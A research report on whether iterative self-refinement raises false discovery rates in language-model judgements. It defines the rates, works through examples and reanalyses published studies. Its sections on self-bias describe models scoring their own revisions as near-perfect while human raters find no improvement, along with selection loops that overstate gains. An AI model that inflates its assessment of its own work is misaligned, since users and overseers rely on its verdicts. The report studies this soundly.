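# Does Iterative Self-Refinement Raise False Discovery Rates in Language-Model Judgements?

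## How self-refinement works and what a false discovery rate measures

In self-refinement, a large language model produces an output, criticises it, and revises it in response, for one or more rounds. This needs no further training because each step is just another prompt to the same model. A large language model can also act as a judge, which here means deciding whether to accept a claim, an answer or a plan.

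The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of accepted claims that are false. The term comes from statistics, where a "discovery" is a result that passes a significance test. The rate matters for any system that proposes scientific claims, because its users mostly see only the claims it accepts. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a 2026 benchmark of AI-generated scientific claims, reports that iterative self-refinement raised the FDR in every model tested, although one would expect a second look to lower it.

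### The loop, on one example

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) builds the loop from one model with three prompts, for generating a draft, giving feedback on it and refining it. In one example, the task is to write a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N. The model's first draft goes through the numbers one at a time and keeps a running total, which is correct but slow. The feedback prompt contains this draft, and the model's feedback describes it as brute force and suggests using the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead. The refine prompt contains the task, the draft and the feedback, and the model's output is a one-line function that uses the formula.

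In symbols, let M be the model, x the task, y₀ the first draft and ‖ the joining of texts end to end. Then

y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)

fb_k = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_k)

y_(k+1) = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ y_k ‖ fb_k)

where p_gen, p_fb and p_refine are the three prompts and k counts the rounds. The last line carries the whole history of drafts and criticisms, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the main experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop.

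That signal is a verdict. *Double-Checker* (2025) makes this explicit with a prompt that requires each critique to end in "right", which ends the loop, or "wrong", which triggers another revision. So even a loop meant only to improve an answer includes a step that judges it.

The loop's benefit in 2023 depended heavily on the task. Madaan and colleagues report that it raised GPT-4's preference score on dialogue replies from 25.4% to 74.6%, but raised its solve rate on school mathematics only from 92.9% to 93.1%. They attribute the small gain in mathematics to the critic, which often failed to detect whether there was an error. For ChatGPT, the feedback on 94% of the mathematics problems was that everything looked good.

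### What the loop revises, and where the criticism comes from

Suppose a model has to judge the claim that a certain gene variant raises the risk of a disease. In a fixed-claim loop, the claim stays the same and the model revises only its verdict. It might accept the claim, criticise its reasons for accepting, and then accept again or change its mind. In a revised-claim loop, the model rewrites the claim, perhaps to say that the variant raises the risk in women over sixty, and then judges the new claim. The function that sums numbers came from a revised-claim loop.

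A judge's errors are easier to interpret when the claim being judged stays fixed. *Verification Mirage* (2026) has a model check fixed candidate answers to questions about medical images. The odds that the check went wrong were 56.2 times higher when the candidate was wrong than when it was correct, so the errors leaned heavily towards endorsing wrong answers. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) instead studies claims that change, as a model criticises and rewrites its solutions to mathematics problems. It therefore has to track how many wrong answers become correct and how many correct ones become wrong. Adding an explicit critic raised the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, from 27.5% to 32.5% on one set of competition problems.

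Some loops are harder to classify. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 edits the abstracts of machine-learning papers for ten rounds under an instruction to preserve every claim and number. This is a fixed-claim loop only to the extent that the model follows the instruction, so the experiment includes a judge that scores whether the meaning stayed the same.

Self-refinement methods also differ in where the criticism comes from. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the usual procedure into an initial response, feedback and refinement, and sorts the literature by the source of the feedback. That source may be the model alone, a tool such as a code interpreter, a search engine, a model with special training, or an "oracle", meaning the correct answer itself. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning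 Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses "intrinsic self-correction" to mean revision without any information from outside the model. This report treats all other feedback as external.

Whether self-refinement raises or lowers accuracy can depend on who or what decides when to stop. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where its first answers scored 75.8%. Revision raised the score to 89.7% when the correct label determined whether to stop, but one round of revision lowered it to 38.1% when the model had to decide for itself. Stopping based on the correct label prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, but that label isn't available in ordinary use. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

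### Four counts and the rates that come from them

Each claim is either true or false, and the judge either accepts it or does not, however many rounds the loop runs. Let N be the number of claims judged and b the base rate, the share of them that are true. The true positive rate t is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate f (FPR) is the share of false claims that it accepts. These give the following four counts.

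| | Accepted | Not accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | btN | b(1 − t)N | bN |
| False claims | (1 − b)fN | (1 − b)(1 − f)N | (1 − b)N |

Statisticians call f the Type I error rate and t the power of a test. In hypothesis testing, one makes a discovery by *rejecting* the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect, so rejecting it corresponds to accepting a claim.

The false discovery rate uses only the "Accepted" column. Divide the false claims in it by everything in it, and N cancels:

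FDR = (1 − b)f / [(1 − b)f + bt]

Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, restates a theorem from his 2001 paper that gives the corresponding formula for independent tests with one shared rejection rule. By that theorem, the false discovery rate is the posterior probability that a claim is false, given that the judge accepted it. In machine learning, the complement, 1 − FDR, is called precision.

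FPR and FDR have the same numerator but different denominators, and people often confuse them. An FPR of 10% means that one false claim in ten is accepted, not that one accepted claim in ten is false. Published labels can also be ambiguous. *ReFlect* (2026), which tests checking modules for long chains of reasoning, describes its "false-positive rate" as the fraction of problems that a module marked correct although the answer was wrong, and reports values from 76% to 98%. Taken literally, that is a share of all problems, which is neither FPR nor FDR, but the intended denominator may be wrong answers, which would make it an FPR, or approved answers, which would make it an FDR.

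The role of the base rate is clearer when the formula is in the form of odds:

FDR / (1 − FDR) = [(1 − b) / b] × (f / t)

The false discovery rate depends on the judge only through the ratio f/t. It also depends on the mixture of claims, which can outweigh the judge's effect. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, gives an example in which a "positive" is a citation that the tool flags as invented. If 2% of citations are invented, which *HALLMARK* treats as realistic for a publication venue, even the best independent verifier reaches a precision of only about 16%, so roughly five in six flags are false alarms. If half of the citations were invented and f and t stayed the same, the odds formula implies that only about one in ten of the same verifier's flags would be false alarms.

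The formula also applies to ChatGPT's critic in the mathematics task. ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the problems at the first attempt, and its feedback approved 94% of solutions. Assuming both figures describe the same first drafts, at least 19 in every 100 solutions were wrong but approved, even if the critic approved every correct one. That puts f at 76% or more and the FDR among approved solutions between 20% and 27%, compared with 25% without a critic.

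### Accuracy can rise while the false discovery rate rises

Suppose a judge evaluates 100 claims, of which 50 are true. Before refinement, it accepts half of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones, so t = 0.5 and f = 0.1. After refinement, it accepts more of both, so t = 0.8 and f = 0.2.

| | Before refinement | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 25 | 40 |
| False claims accepted | 5 | 10 |
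| True claims rejected | 25 | 10 |
| False claims rejected | 45 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| FDR | 5/30 = 16.7% | 10/50 = 20% |

The judge is right more often, but a larger share of what it accepts is false. Accuracy is bt + (1 − b)(1 − f), so it rises when the judge gains more correct acceptances than it loses correct rejections. Here it gained 15 and lost 5. With the base rate held constant, the FDR depends on the ratio f/t, so it rises exactly when f grows by a larger factor than t. Here f doubled, while t grew only by a factor of 1.6.

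A very strict judge gives the reverse pattern. With t = 0.2 and f = 0.02, it accepts ten true claims and one false one. Its FDR is low, at 9.1%, but its accuracy is only 59% because it rejects forty true claims.

The example also assumes that half of the claims are true, and the share may be much lower for a system that generates new hypotheses. If only 10 of the 100 claims are true, the same change in the judge raises the FDR from 64.3% to 69.2%, and accuracy now falls from 86% to 80%. A benchmark with equal numbers of true and false claims can therefore show refinement improving accuracy even when the same judge would get worse on both measures with the claims a real system produces.

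### Expected rates, observed proportions and judges that accept nothing

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) defines the FDR as E(V/R), where V is the number of false discoveries and R is the number of all discoveries. E(V/R) is the average of that proportion over many hypothetical repetitions of the study. Any one study gives only one value of V/R, which *HDS2 FDR*, a university course page, calls the false discovery proportion. Studies of language models nearly always report an observed proportion and call it the FDR.

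The difference between the observed proportion of false discoveries and the true rate matters mainly in small samples. *QED* (2026) describes a system that writes mathematical proofs. The system's verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and human experts later confirmed all 17. The observed proportion of false discoveries is therefore zero, but if we treat the 17 as independent draws, a true rate of up to about 16% is still compatible with that result at the usual 95% level.

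Sampling can also distort the figure. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts read 100 claims that a verifier had accepted and found 5 wrong. Some of the 100 were drawn separately from claims that a second judge had disputed, and 27.3% of these were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the randomly chosen claims. After reweighting, the estimate for all accepted claims is 3.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

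A measured false discovery rate (FDR) also depends on who decides which claims are false. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) separates the verifier's score from an oracle label that the loop never observes, and aims to control the FDR according to the oracle. Where no such label exists, researchers have to build a substitute. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) measures an "empirical" FDR by giving each proposed hypothesis to a fresh agent, which tries to falsify it on 100 new queries. This is a sensible design, but the resulting FDR is an estimate, because the test can reject a true hypothesis or pass a false one by chance.

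Abstention causes a different problem. Many judges are allowed to answer "uncertain" instead of accepting or rejecting a claim. Claims marked uncertain still count in the denominators of t and f, as claims not accepted, but are excluded from the FDR. If a judge accepts nothing, the proportion of false claims among those accepted is 0/0. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* treats the rate as undefined in that case, and reports that this happened in many of its conditions. Benjamini and Hochberg set the proportion to zero, reasoning that someone who makes no discoveries can make no false ones. Storey prefers a "positive" false discovery rate, which averages only over cases with at least one discovery.

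The choice of convention can change a comparison a great deal. If a judge accepts nothing in five of ten test sets, and 40% of what it accepts in the other five is false, its average FDR is 20% under the Benjamini–Hochberg convention and 40% under Storey's. A judge that abstains on everything is useless, yet it gets a perfect zero under the first convention and is left out of the comparison if the rate is treated as undefined. An FDR is therefore hard to interpret without the number of accepted claims.

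Abstention lowers the FDR only if the judge abstains on a larger share of the false claims it would otherwise accept than of the true ones. If the refined judge in the worked example switched to "uncertain" on a random half of the 50 claims it accepts, it would on average accept 20 true claims and 5 false ones, and the FDR would still be 20%.

### Why rewriting the claim moves the base rate

In a fixed-claim loop b cannot change. The same claims are true before and after, so any movement in the FDR comes from f and t. A revised-claim loop can turn false claims into true ones and true claims into false ones. If revision repairs a share c of the false claims and spoils a share d of the true ones, the new base rate is

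b′ = b(1 − d) + (1 − b)c

Revision has a harder time improving accuracy when most first answers are already correct, because there are few errors to fix and many correct answers that it could make wrong. If 90% of first answers are correct and revision makes 5% of those wrong, it must fix 45% of the wrong answers to keep accuracy the same. In Huang and colleagues' intrinsic self-correction experiments, two rounds of revision lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

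The effect on the FDR can be large even when the judge stays exactly as it was. Put a judge with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 behind GPT-3.5's answers on CommonSenseQA. With the first answers, 75.8% of them correct, the FDR would be 7.4%. With the answers after one round of intrinsic revision, 38.1% correct, it would be 28.9%. With the oracle-guided answers it would be 2.8%. (The judge here is hypothetical; the three base rates are the measured ones.)

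Usually, though, revision also changes the judge's error rates, because they are averages over a particular set of claims and rewriting replaces that set. A rewrite that makes a false claim sound more careful can raise f even if the judge applies the same standard as before. The FDR can therefore rise even when the answers improve. Suppose again that b = 0.5, t = 0.5 and f = 0.1, which gives an FDR of 16.7%. If revision raises b, the share of true claims, to 0.6, while t rises to 0.8 and f to 0.3, the FDR rises to 20%.

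A revision may also make a claim true by weakening it. "The variant raises the risk" might be false, while "the variant may be associated with the risk in some groups" is true but much less worth knowing. Such a revision raises the base rate of true claims without adding knowledge. In an experiment, the old labels no longer apply once the wording has changed, so someone has to establish the truth of each revised claim afresh and check that it still answers the original question.

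## The case that refinement raises false discoveries: direct tests

Two studies come close to testing directly whether self-refinement raises the FDR. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* reports a rise, but its abstract gives no figures for it. A 2025 paper on POPPER, a system that uses language models to test scientific hypotheses against data, gives error rates with and without a critic. The FDRs implied by those rates are higher with the critic on two sets of hypotheses and lower on a third.

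### The Propose-Critique-Falsify benchmark

*Propose, Critique, Falsify*, whose abstract is on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), presents a benchmark designed mainly to test whether a multi-agent pipeline can lower the FDR of AI-generated scientific claims. Such a pipeline assigns different roles to separate model calls, and the title suggests that the roles here are proposing a claim, criticising it and trying to refute it. The benchmark covers three domains: checking biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments, and judging whether a scientific idea is new. It tests five models, of which the abstract names Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

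The paper devotes one sentence to self-refinement, reporting that it "consistently increases false discovery rates across all models tested". If refinement were equally likely to raise or lower the FDR, the chance of a rise in all five models would be 1 in 32. But the models presumably judged the same claims with similar prompts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

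The abstract names no authors and does not give the FDR before or after refinement, the number of claims, or the number of rounds. Its wording would fit a rise from 10% to 12% or from 10% to 60%. It is also unclear whether the FDR rose in all three domains or only on average.

It is also unclear from the abstract whether the loop revised the verdicts or the claims, so the rise could come from a change in the judge's error rates or from worse claims.

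The FDR can rise even if the models accept no additional false claims. Suppose a model accepts 20 true claims and 5 false ones, for an FDR of 20%. After criticising its own reasoning, it switches to "uncertain" on 10 of the true claims but none of the false ones. The FDR is now 5/15, or 33%, although the model has become more cautious. "Uncertain" verdicts were common in the benchmark, so this could have happened there. Without the counts of accepted claims, one can't distinguish this case from one in which refinement made the models gullible. For now, the finding gives reason to expect a rise in the FDR but doesn't measure it.

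### Why the figure of 0.75 says little about refinement

The only false discovery rate in the abstract, 0.75, is for the multi-agent pipeline, not self-refinement. Under the pipeline, GPT-5.4 labelled nearly all claims as valid, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too conservative.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, found similar caution in a different pipeline. Two roles proposed quoted findings, a third audited them, and ordinary code derived the verdict. On 300 fact-checking claims, the pipeline abstained almost half the time and gave 153 to 164 correct verdicts, depending on which models filled the roles. A single call to a 9-billion-parameter model gave 186. Neither result comes from one model revising its own work.

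GPT-5.4's figure also depends heavily on the mix of claims. When a judge accepts everything, t and f both equal 1, and the formula for the FDR reduces to

FDR = (1 − b) / [(1 − b) + b] = 1 − b

which is the share of false claims in the test set. A judge that accepted every claim would therefore have an FDR of 75% if three quarters of the claims were false, and 50% if half of them were.

The share of false claims in the test set can be estimated from the FDR. Suppose GPT-5.4 accepted 95 of every 100 claims. At an FDR of 0.75, about 71 of those 95 were false. The other 5 could be anything from all true to all false, so the test set contained about 71 to 76 false claims per 100. The FDR therefore mostly reflects a test set in which about three quarters of the claims were false, and a judge that accepted nearly all of them.

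If GPT-5.4 already accepted nearly every claim in a single pass, its FDR was close to the ceiling, and refinement could hardly have raised it unless the claims themselves got worse. The abstract does not report GPT-5.4's single-pass results.

### The POPPER baselines

The best available numbers come from an experiment designed for another purpose. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin et al., 2025) introduces POPPER, which tests a hypothesis through a series of statistical experiments and combines their results as e-values, a measure of evidence that allows testing to stop at any time. The paper compares POPPER with simpler methods, two of which differ mainly in that one adds a critic. CodeGen has a model write code that tests the hypothesis on the available data. Self-Refine, which follows the method of Madaan and colleagues, adds a critic that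 revises CodeGen's output. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The paper's description of these methods does not state how many rounds the critic ran.

TargetVal-IL2 contains 20 hypotheses that a laboratory gene-editing screen supported. A typical one is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. TargetVal-IFNG is the equivalent set for interferon-gamma, another immune protein. DiscoveryBench contributes 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, including sociology and economics.

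Huang, Jin and colleagues created false hypotheses by randomly shuffling the columns of the data. This destroys any real relationship between the variables, so a method that still reports one has made a false discovery. They created 50 false hypotheses for each TargetVal set, and as many false hypotheses as true ones for DiscoveryBench. The methods were supposed to keep the false positive rate at 10% or less.

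The paper reports the FPR and the true positive rate (TPR) but not the FDR. The last column below gives the FDR, calculated from those two rates and the numbers of true and false hypotheses. Figures after "±" are standard deviations across runs.

| Hypotheses | Method | FPR | TPR | FDR (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TargetVal-IL2 | CodeGen | 0.020 ± 0.014 | 0.140 ± 0.022 | 26% |
| | Self-Refine | 0.100 ± 0.069 | 0.183 ± 0.029 | 58% |
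| TargetVal-IFNG | CodeGen | 0.004 ± 0.009 | 0.040 ± 0.042 | 20% |
| | Self-Refine | 0.067 ± 0.064 | 0.067 ± 0.064 | 71% |
| DiscoveryBench | CodeGen | 0.145 ± 0.031 | 0.378 ± 0.066 | 28% |
| | Self-Refine | 0.117 ± 0.028 | 0.476 ± 0.066 | 20% |

On TargetVal-IL2, for example, CodeGen accepted 1 of the 50 false hypotheses and 2.8 of the 20 true ones in an average run, so its FDR was 1/3.8, or 26%. With the critic, it accepted 5 false hypotheses and about 3.7 true ones, so more than half of its discoveries were false. On both TargetVal sets, the critic made the method accept more true and more false hypotheses, but the FPR grew by a much larger factor than the TPR. On DiscoveryBench, the critic lowered the FPR and raised the TPR.

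The base rates affect the size of these changes but not their direction. With equal numbers of true and false hypotheses, the FDR would still have risen on TargetVal-IL2, from 12.5% to 35%.

The published table also marks which methods kept their FPR under control, and these marks are misleading here. Self-Refine passes on TargetVal-IL2, where the critic multiplied the FPR by five, because 0.100 is exactly the permitted level. It fails on DiscoveryBench, where the critic lowered the FPR. (By the paper's own criterion it should have passed there too, since 0.1 lies within one standard deviation of 0.117.)

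#### How few discoveries these rates rest on

The TargetVal percentages are less reliable than they look because they are based on very few hypotheses. CodeGen's rates on TargetVal-IFNG correspond to four true hypotheses and one false one across five runs combined, which gives an FDR of 20%. One more false discovery would have raised it to 33%.

The paper reports five runs for every method, but Self-Refine's results don't fit that number. Five runs on 20 hypotheses give 100 verdicts, so a TPR of 0.183 would require 18.3 acceptances. The TPR does fit three runs, with 11 acceptances in 60 verdicts. If there were three runs, Self-Refine accepted 11 true and 15 false hypotheses in total on TargetVal-IL2, and the standard deviation implies that the false acceptances were spread unevenly across runs, either 7, 7 and 1 or 3, 3 and 9.

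Self-Refine's result on TargetVal-IFNG has a worse problem, because its FPR and TPR are identical down to the standard deviation. The value is possible for the FPR, since 1, 2 and 7 false hypotheses out of 50 give 0.067 ± 0.064, but no three whole-number counts out of 20 give it for the TPR. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the FPR into the TPR cell, in which case the true TPR is unknown and the FDR of 71% is unreliable.

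Despite this error, Self-Refine's FDR was probably higher than CodeGen's. Self-Refine accepted 10 false hypotheses in three runs, so its FDR would equal CodeGen's 20% only if it had also accepted 40 of the 60 true ones. That would be a TPR of 67%, higher than POPPER's 59%. If its TPR was the same as on TargetVal-IL2, its FDR was about 48%.

If each verdict were an independent trial, a rise from 5 acceptances in 250 to 15 in 150 would be very unlikely by chance. But the runs probably reused the same hypotheses, and the results varied a lot between runs. The change in the FPR is not significant at the 5% level on any of the three sets under Welch's t-test, which compares averages across runs and allows for unequal spread. The fall on DiscoveryBench is at least based on more discoveries, about 45 to 50 per run, compared with one to nine on TargetVal.

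#### What the critic changed

The critic in this experiment revised the analysis code. It did not rewrite the hypothesis or ask the model to reconsider a verdict. The base rate was therefore fixed, as in a fixed-claim loop, but the evidence behind the verdict could change with each revision.

The rise may therefore have a fairly innocent explanation. CodeGen accepted almost nothing on the TargetVal sets, whether true or false, as one would expect if many of its analyses crashed or tested the wrong thing. A critic that repaired such code would turn failed analyses into working tests, and a working test at the 10% level wrongly accepts about one false hypothesis in ten. After refinement, the three FPRs were 0.100, 0.067 and 0.117, all close to that level. On this account, the critic fixed the code without lowering the standard of evidence, but the repaired tests were still too weak to find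 many true hypotheses, so false ones made up a larger share of those accepted.

A less benign explanation is that revising the code gave the model more chances to find a significant result. The revised code could help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper's error analysis covers only POPPER's own failures. Among 128 of those failures, the most common problem was misreading a p-value, and there were no signs of models searching for a significant result.

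Changing the model had the opposite effect from adding a critic on every set. When CodeGen used o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the calculated FDR fell to about 12% on TargetVal-IL2 and to zero on TargetVal-IFNG, but rose to 37% on DiscoveryBench. The critic's effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet may therefore not carry over to a different model.

POPPER also uses self-refinement when a model designs each experiment. The model criticises its own design and checks, among other things, whether the experiment is logically relevant to the hypothesis. A separate model call then scores that relevance, and POPPER discards designs with low scores. With this second check, the calculated FDR on TargetVal-IL2 was 26%, the same as CodeGen's, but POPPER accepted about 16 hypotheses per run, compared with CodeGen's 4. Without the second check, the FDR was 49%. So the model's self-criticism let through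 many irrelevant experiments that a separate check would have caught. But no version of POPPER omitted self-refinement, so we can't tell whether the self-criticism raised the FDR or failed to lower it enough.

### How far the general claim holds

I don't think these two studies support the claim that refinement raises the FDR in general. On DiscoveryBench, where the FDR was measured over the most discoveries, it fell. That result doesn't contradict *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, which tested other tasks and probably other kinds of revision, but it does mean that the rise in all five of that paper's models need not extend to a sixth model on a different task. The two studies do support the weaker claim that adding a critic can raise the FDR a good deal, even when it also helps the model find more true hypotheses.

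Later work from 2026 offers partial checks, though none of the experiments below compares the FDR before and after refinement.

The closest test is a five-round loop in *Verification Mirage*, in which six small open models answer questions about medical images. In each round, a fresh call to the same model, the verifier, judges the current answer, and its verdict and explanation go into the prompt for the next attempt. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval, while the loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%.

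The paper also reports that 87.7% of the initially wrong cases received at least one false approval over the five rounds. This number can't fall as rounds are added, because earlier false approvals still count, so it isn't evidence that the judge got worse. A rough calculation suggests that the FDR rose only slightly. In single checks, the verifiers accepted about 73% of wrong answers and, as their balanced accuracy implies, 84% of correct ones. If those rates held throughout the loop, the fall in accuracy would have raised the FDR from about 55% to 58%.

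*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) reports an FDR, which it calls the "false-accept rate". Its models translate reasoning problems into logic programs and revise them in a loop, which raised average performance from 54.6% to 78.0%. Yet more than a third of the outputs that DeepSeek V3 approved were wrong. A loop that improves performance can therefore leave a high FDR, but the paper doesn't give the same figure for unrevised programs, so it doesn't show that the loop caused the high FDR.

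Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, measured how revision changes the share of answers that are actually valid. In a stress test on school mathematics problems, this share was 60.6 percentage points higher under a rule that stopped after an average of 0.72 rounds of repair than under a loop that always ran five rounds. If the judge's error rates stay the same, a lower base rate of valid answers must raise the FDR. However, a stress test is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

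*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) provides less clear evidence. Models that stopped at later rounds had flagged more of their wrong answers but left far fewer of their correct answers unflagged. Both f and t therefore fell, and the FDR rises only if t fell by a larger factor than f. The comparison also groups answers by stopping round, and harder problems probably take more rounds, so some of the change may come from problem difficulty rather than repeated checking.

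## First explanation: models rate their own revisions too highly

If refinement does raise the FDR, this may be because models overrate their own revisions. Training teaches a language model to predict the next word, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) argues that a model acting as an evaluator in effect equates quality with predictability. It therefore gives higher scores to text that resembles its own. Revision replaces some of a draft's wording with the model's own, so the score can rise even if the draft hasn't improved. Many loops also keep a revision only if it scores higher than the previous draft. This rule is meant to filter out bad revisions, but when the scores are wrong, it favours the revisions that the model overrates most.

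This explanation requires the overrating to grow with revision. The same model wrote both the old draft and the new one, so if it overrated all its own writing by the same amount, the bias would cancel out when the rule compares them. In a revised-claim loop, the claim would read better each round without becoming any truer. In a fixed-claim loop, revision changes only the reasoning behind the verdict, so the model would have to overrate that reasoning.

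### Self-bias over ten rounds

In an early test, *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) evaluated GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini and three open models on three tasks: translating into English from four languages, including Yoruba and Igbo; writing a text that contains about 30 given words; and solving competition mathematics problems. Each task or language had 100 examples. The loops ran for up to ten rounds and kept a revision only if the model itself scored it higher.

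Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the average gap between the score a model gives its outputs and their true quality:

Bias = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − qᵢ)

where sᵢ is the score the model is expected to give output i, qᵢ is that output's true quality, and n is the number of outputs.

Errors can average zero and still be lopsided, as when many small overestimates offset a few large underestimates. The paper therefore adds a second measure, distance skewness, which compares the typical distance between two errors with the typical distance between one error and another with its sign reversed. Distance skewness is 0 if the errors are symmetric around zero, and 1 if they all have the same size and direction.

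For translation, each minor error lowers the score by one point and each major error by five, down to a minimum of −25. The true scores mostly came from BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference. For Yoruba, a graduate student also scored 50 translations per model before refinement and 50 after ten rounds.

| Model | Round | Human score | Model's own score | Self-bias |
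|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | −15.0 | −6.92 | 8.06 |
| | 10 | −15.1 | −0.52 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | −22.2 | −2.61 | 19.6 |
| | 10 | −21.9 | −0.03 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 0 | −17.3 | −8.92 | 9.62 |
| | 10 | −18.3 | −0.72 | 17.6 |

(For Gemini at round 0, the two scores imply a self-bias of 8.4, not the published 9.62.)

The translations barely changed in quality, and nearly all of the growth in self-bias came from the models raising their own scores. After ten rounds, each model rated its translations as close to perfect, while the human rater deducted points equivalent to three or four major errors from each. GPT-3.5's self-bias grew least, but only because it had already scored its translations near the maximum of zero. Distance skewness also rose, from 0.452 to 0.692 for GPT-4.

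For example, one Yoruba sentence says that a laboratory now has four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first translation described four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. Two rounds later, the translation described "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human rater's score was still −11, but GPT-4's had risen to 0. GPT-4 had changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but the translation still got the animals and their age wrong, and still said they had developed diabetes rather than recovered from it.

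Fluency and understandability did improve over the rounds, as measured by another automatic metric. A judge that confused fluency with accuracy would therefore rate later revisions as more accurate when they were not.

Self-bias can also grow while the outputs get better. In the word-list task, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that contained every required word rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round. GPT-3.5's own estimate rose faster, so its self-bias grew.

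Self-bias also grew over the rounds on mathematics. It still grew when Xu and colleagues replaced the model's score with a vote among ten new solutions, which counts only final answers, not style. A preference for familiar style therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### Paraphrases, larger samples and larger models

Xu and colleagues tested for a style preference more directly. They used a separate translation system, Madlad400-10b, to translate 100 Yoruba sentences, then asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase the translations without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini had scored the original translations too low, but self-bias rose for all three models after paraphrasing.

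Xu and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to a fall in quality, because paraphrasing damaged the translations and the models mistook the damaged versions for improvements. A judge that is poor at detecting translation errors could produce much the same result without preferring its own wording, so the rise does not by itself show that models favour their own style. To separate the two explanations, each model would also have to score the other models' paraphrases, but Xu and colleagues leave bias between different models to future work.

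They also had each of three open models generate several translations of each sentence and keep the one it scored highest. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, self-bias rose from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeekMoE, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral and from 8.75 to 20.9 for LLaMA2-7B.

Using a larger model and adding outside feedback both reduced self-bias. With the largest LLaMA2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, self-bias levelled off after the fifth round, but it kept growing with the 7- and 13-billion versions. The outside feedback came from InstructScore, a separate model with access to the reference translation, and gave only the location, type and severity of each error. With that feedback, GPT-4 corrected the rats in its translation to four-month-old mice, and the human score rose from −11 to −1 in two rounds. But there is little need for a new translation when a correct one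 is already available, so this result mainly shows that GPT-4 could fix errors once another model had found them.

All the models tested are now very old, and the human check used only one rater. The results are strong evidence that self-bias could grow during refinement in 2024, but weak evidence of how much it grows in current models.

### Selection on a noisy score

The rise in self-bias with more candidates doesn't require any self-preference. Suppose several drafts all have a true quality of 7 out of 10, and a judge independently scores each one either 6 or 8 with equal probability. The judge is right on average. But if we keep the higher-scoring of two drafts, its score is 8 unless both got a 6, so it averages 7.5. The highest-scoring of four averages 7.875. The average rises because we tend to keep drafts the judge overrated, even though they are no better than the ones we discard.

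If scoring errors follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of four equally good drafts is overrated by about 1.03 standard deviations on average, and the highest-scoring of sixteen by about 1.77. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses these values to model loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores higher on a small set of test questions. Fixed rules mark the answers, so self-preference can't affect the scores. Even so, with 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 questions the loop hadn't used. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

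A loop can report a large gain even when accuracy has not improved. Hu and Tang started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that already worked well. Loops with 16 questions reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on the unused questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

Noise of this kind could account for much of what Xu and colleagues found. A loop that keeps the best-scoring text over ten rounds selects from eleven drafts, including the original. If all eleven were equally good and the scoring errors were independent, the best score would be about 1.6 standard deviations too high. GPT-4's own score rose by 6.4 points, so noise with a standard deviation of about 4 points would be enough to produce the rise, or somewhat more because scores can't exceed zero. That much noise isn't implausible, since missing a single major error changes the score by 5 points.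 But noise can't explain why GPT-4 already overrated its translations by 8 points at round 0, before any selection.

One can remove the effect of noise by scoring the selected draft again, independently of the score that led to its selection. Hu and Tang did the equivalent by testing the first and current instructions on 64 new questions. This removed the average overstatement of the gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

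Scoring the revisions with a new judge doesn't remove a bias that both judges share. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) models this with a coefficient λ, which is 0 if the new judge's errors are unrelated to the old judge's bias and 1 if the new judge has the same bias in full. In this model, the measured gain is too high by λ times the growth in the old judge's bias over the loop. Using a judge from another company doesn't guarantee a low λ, because different models can share a preference for long or plausible text.

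### Essays that improve only according to the judge

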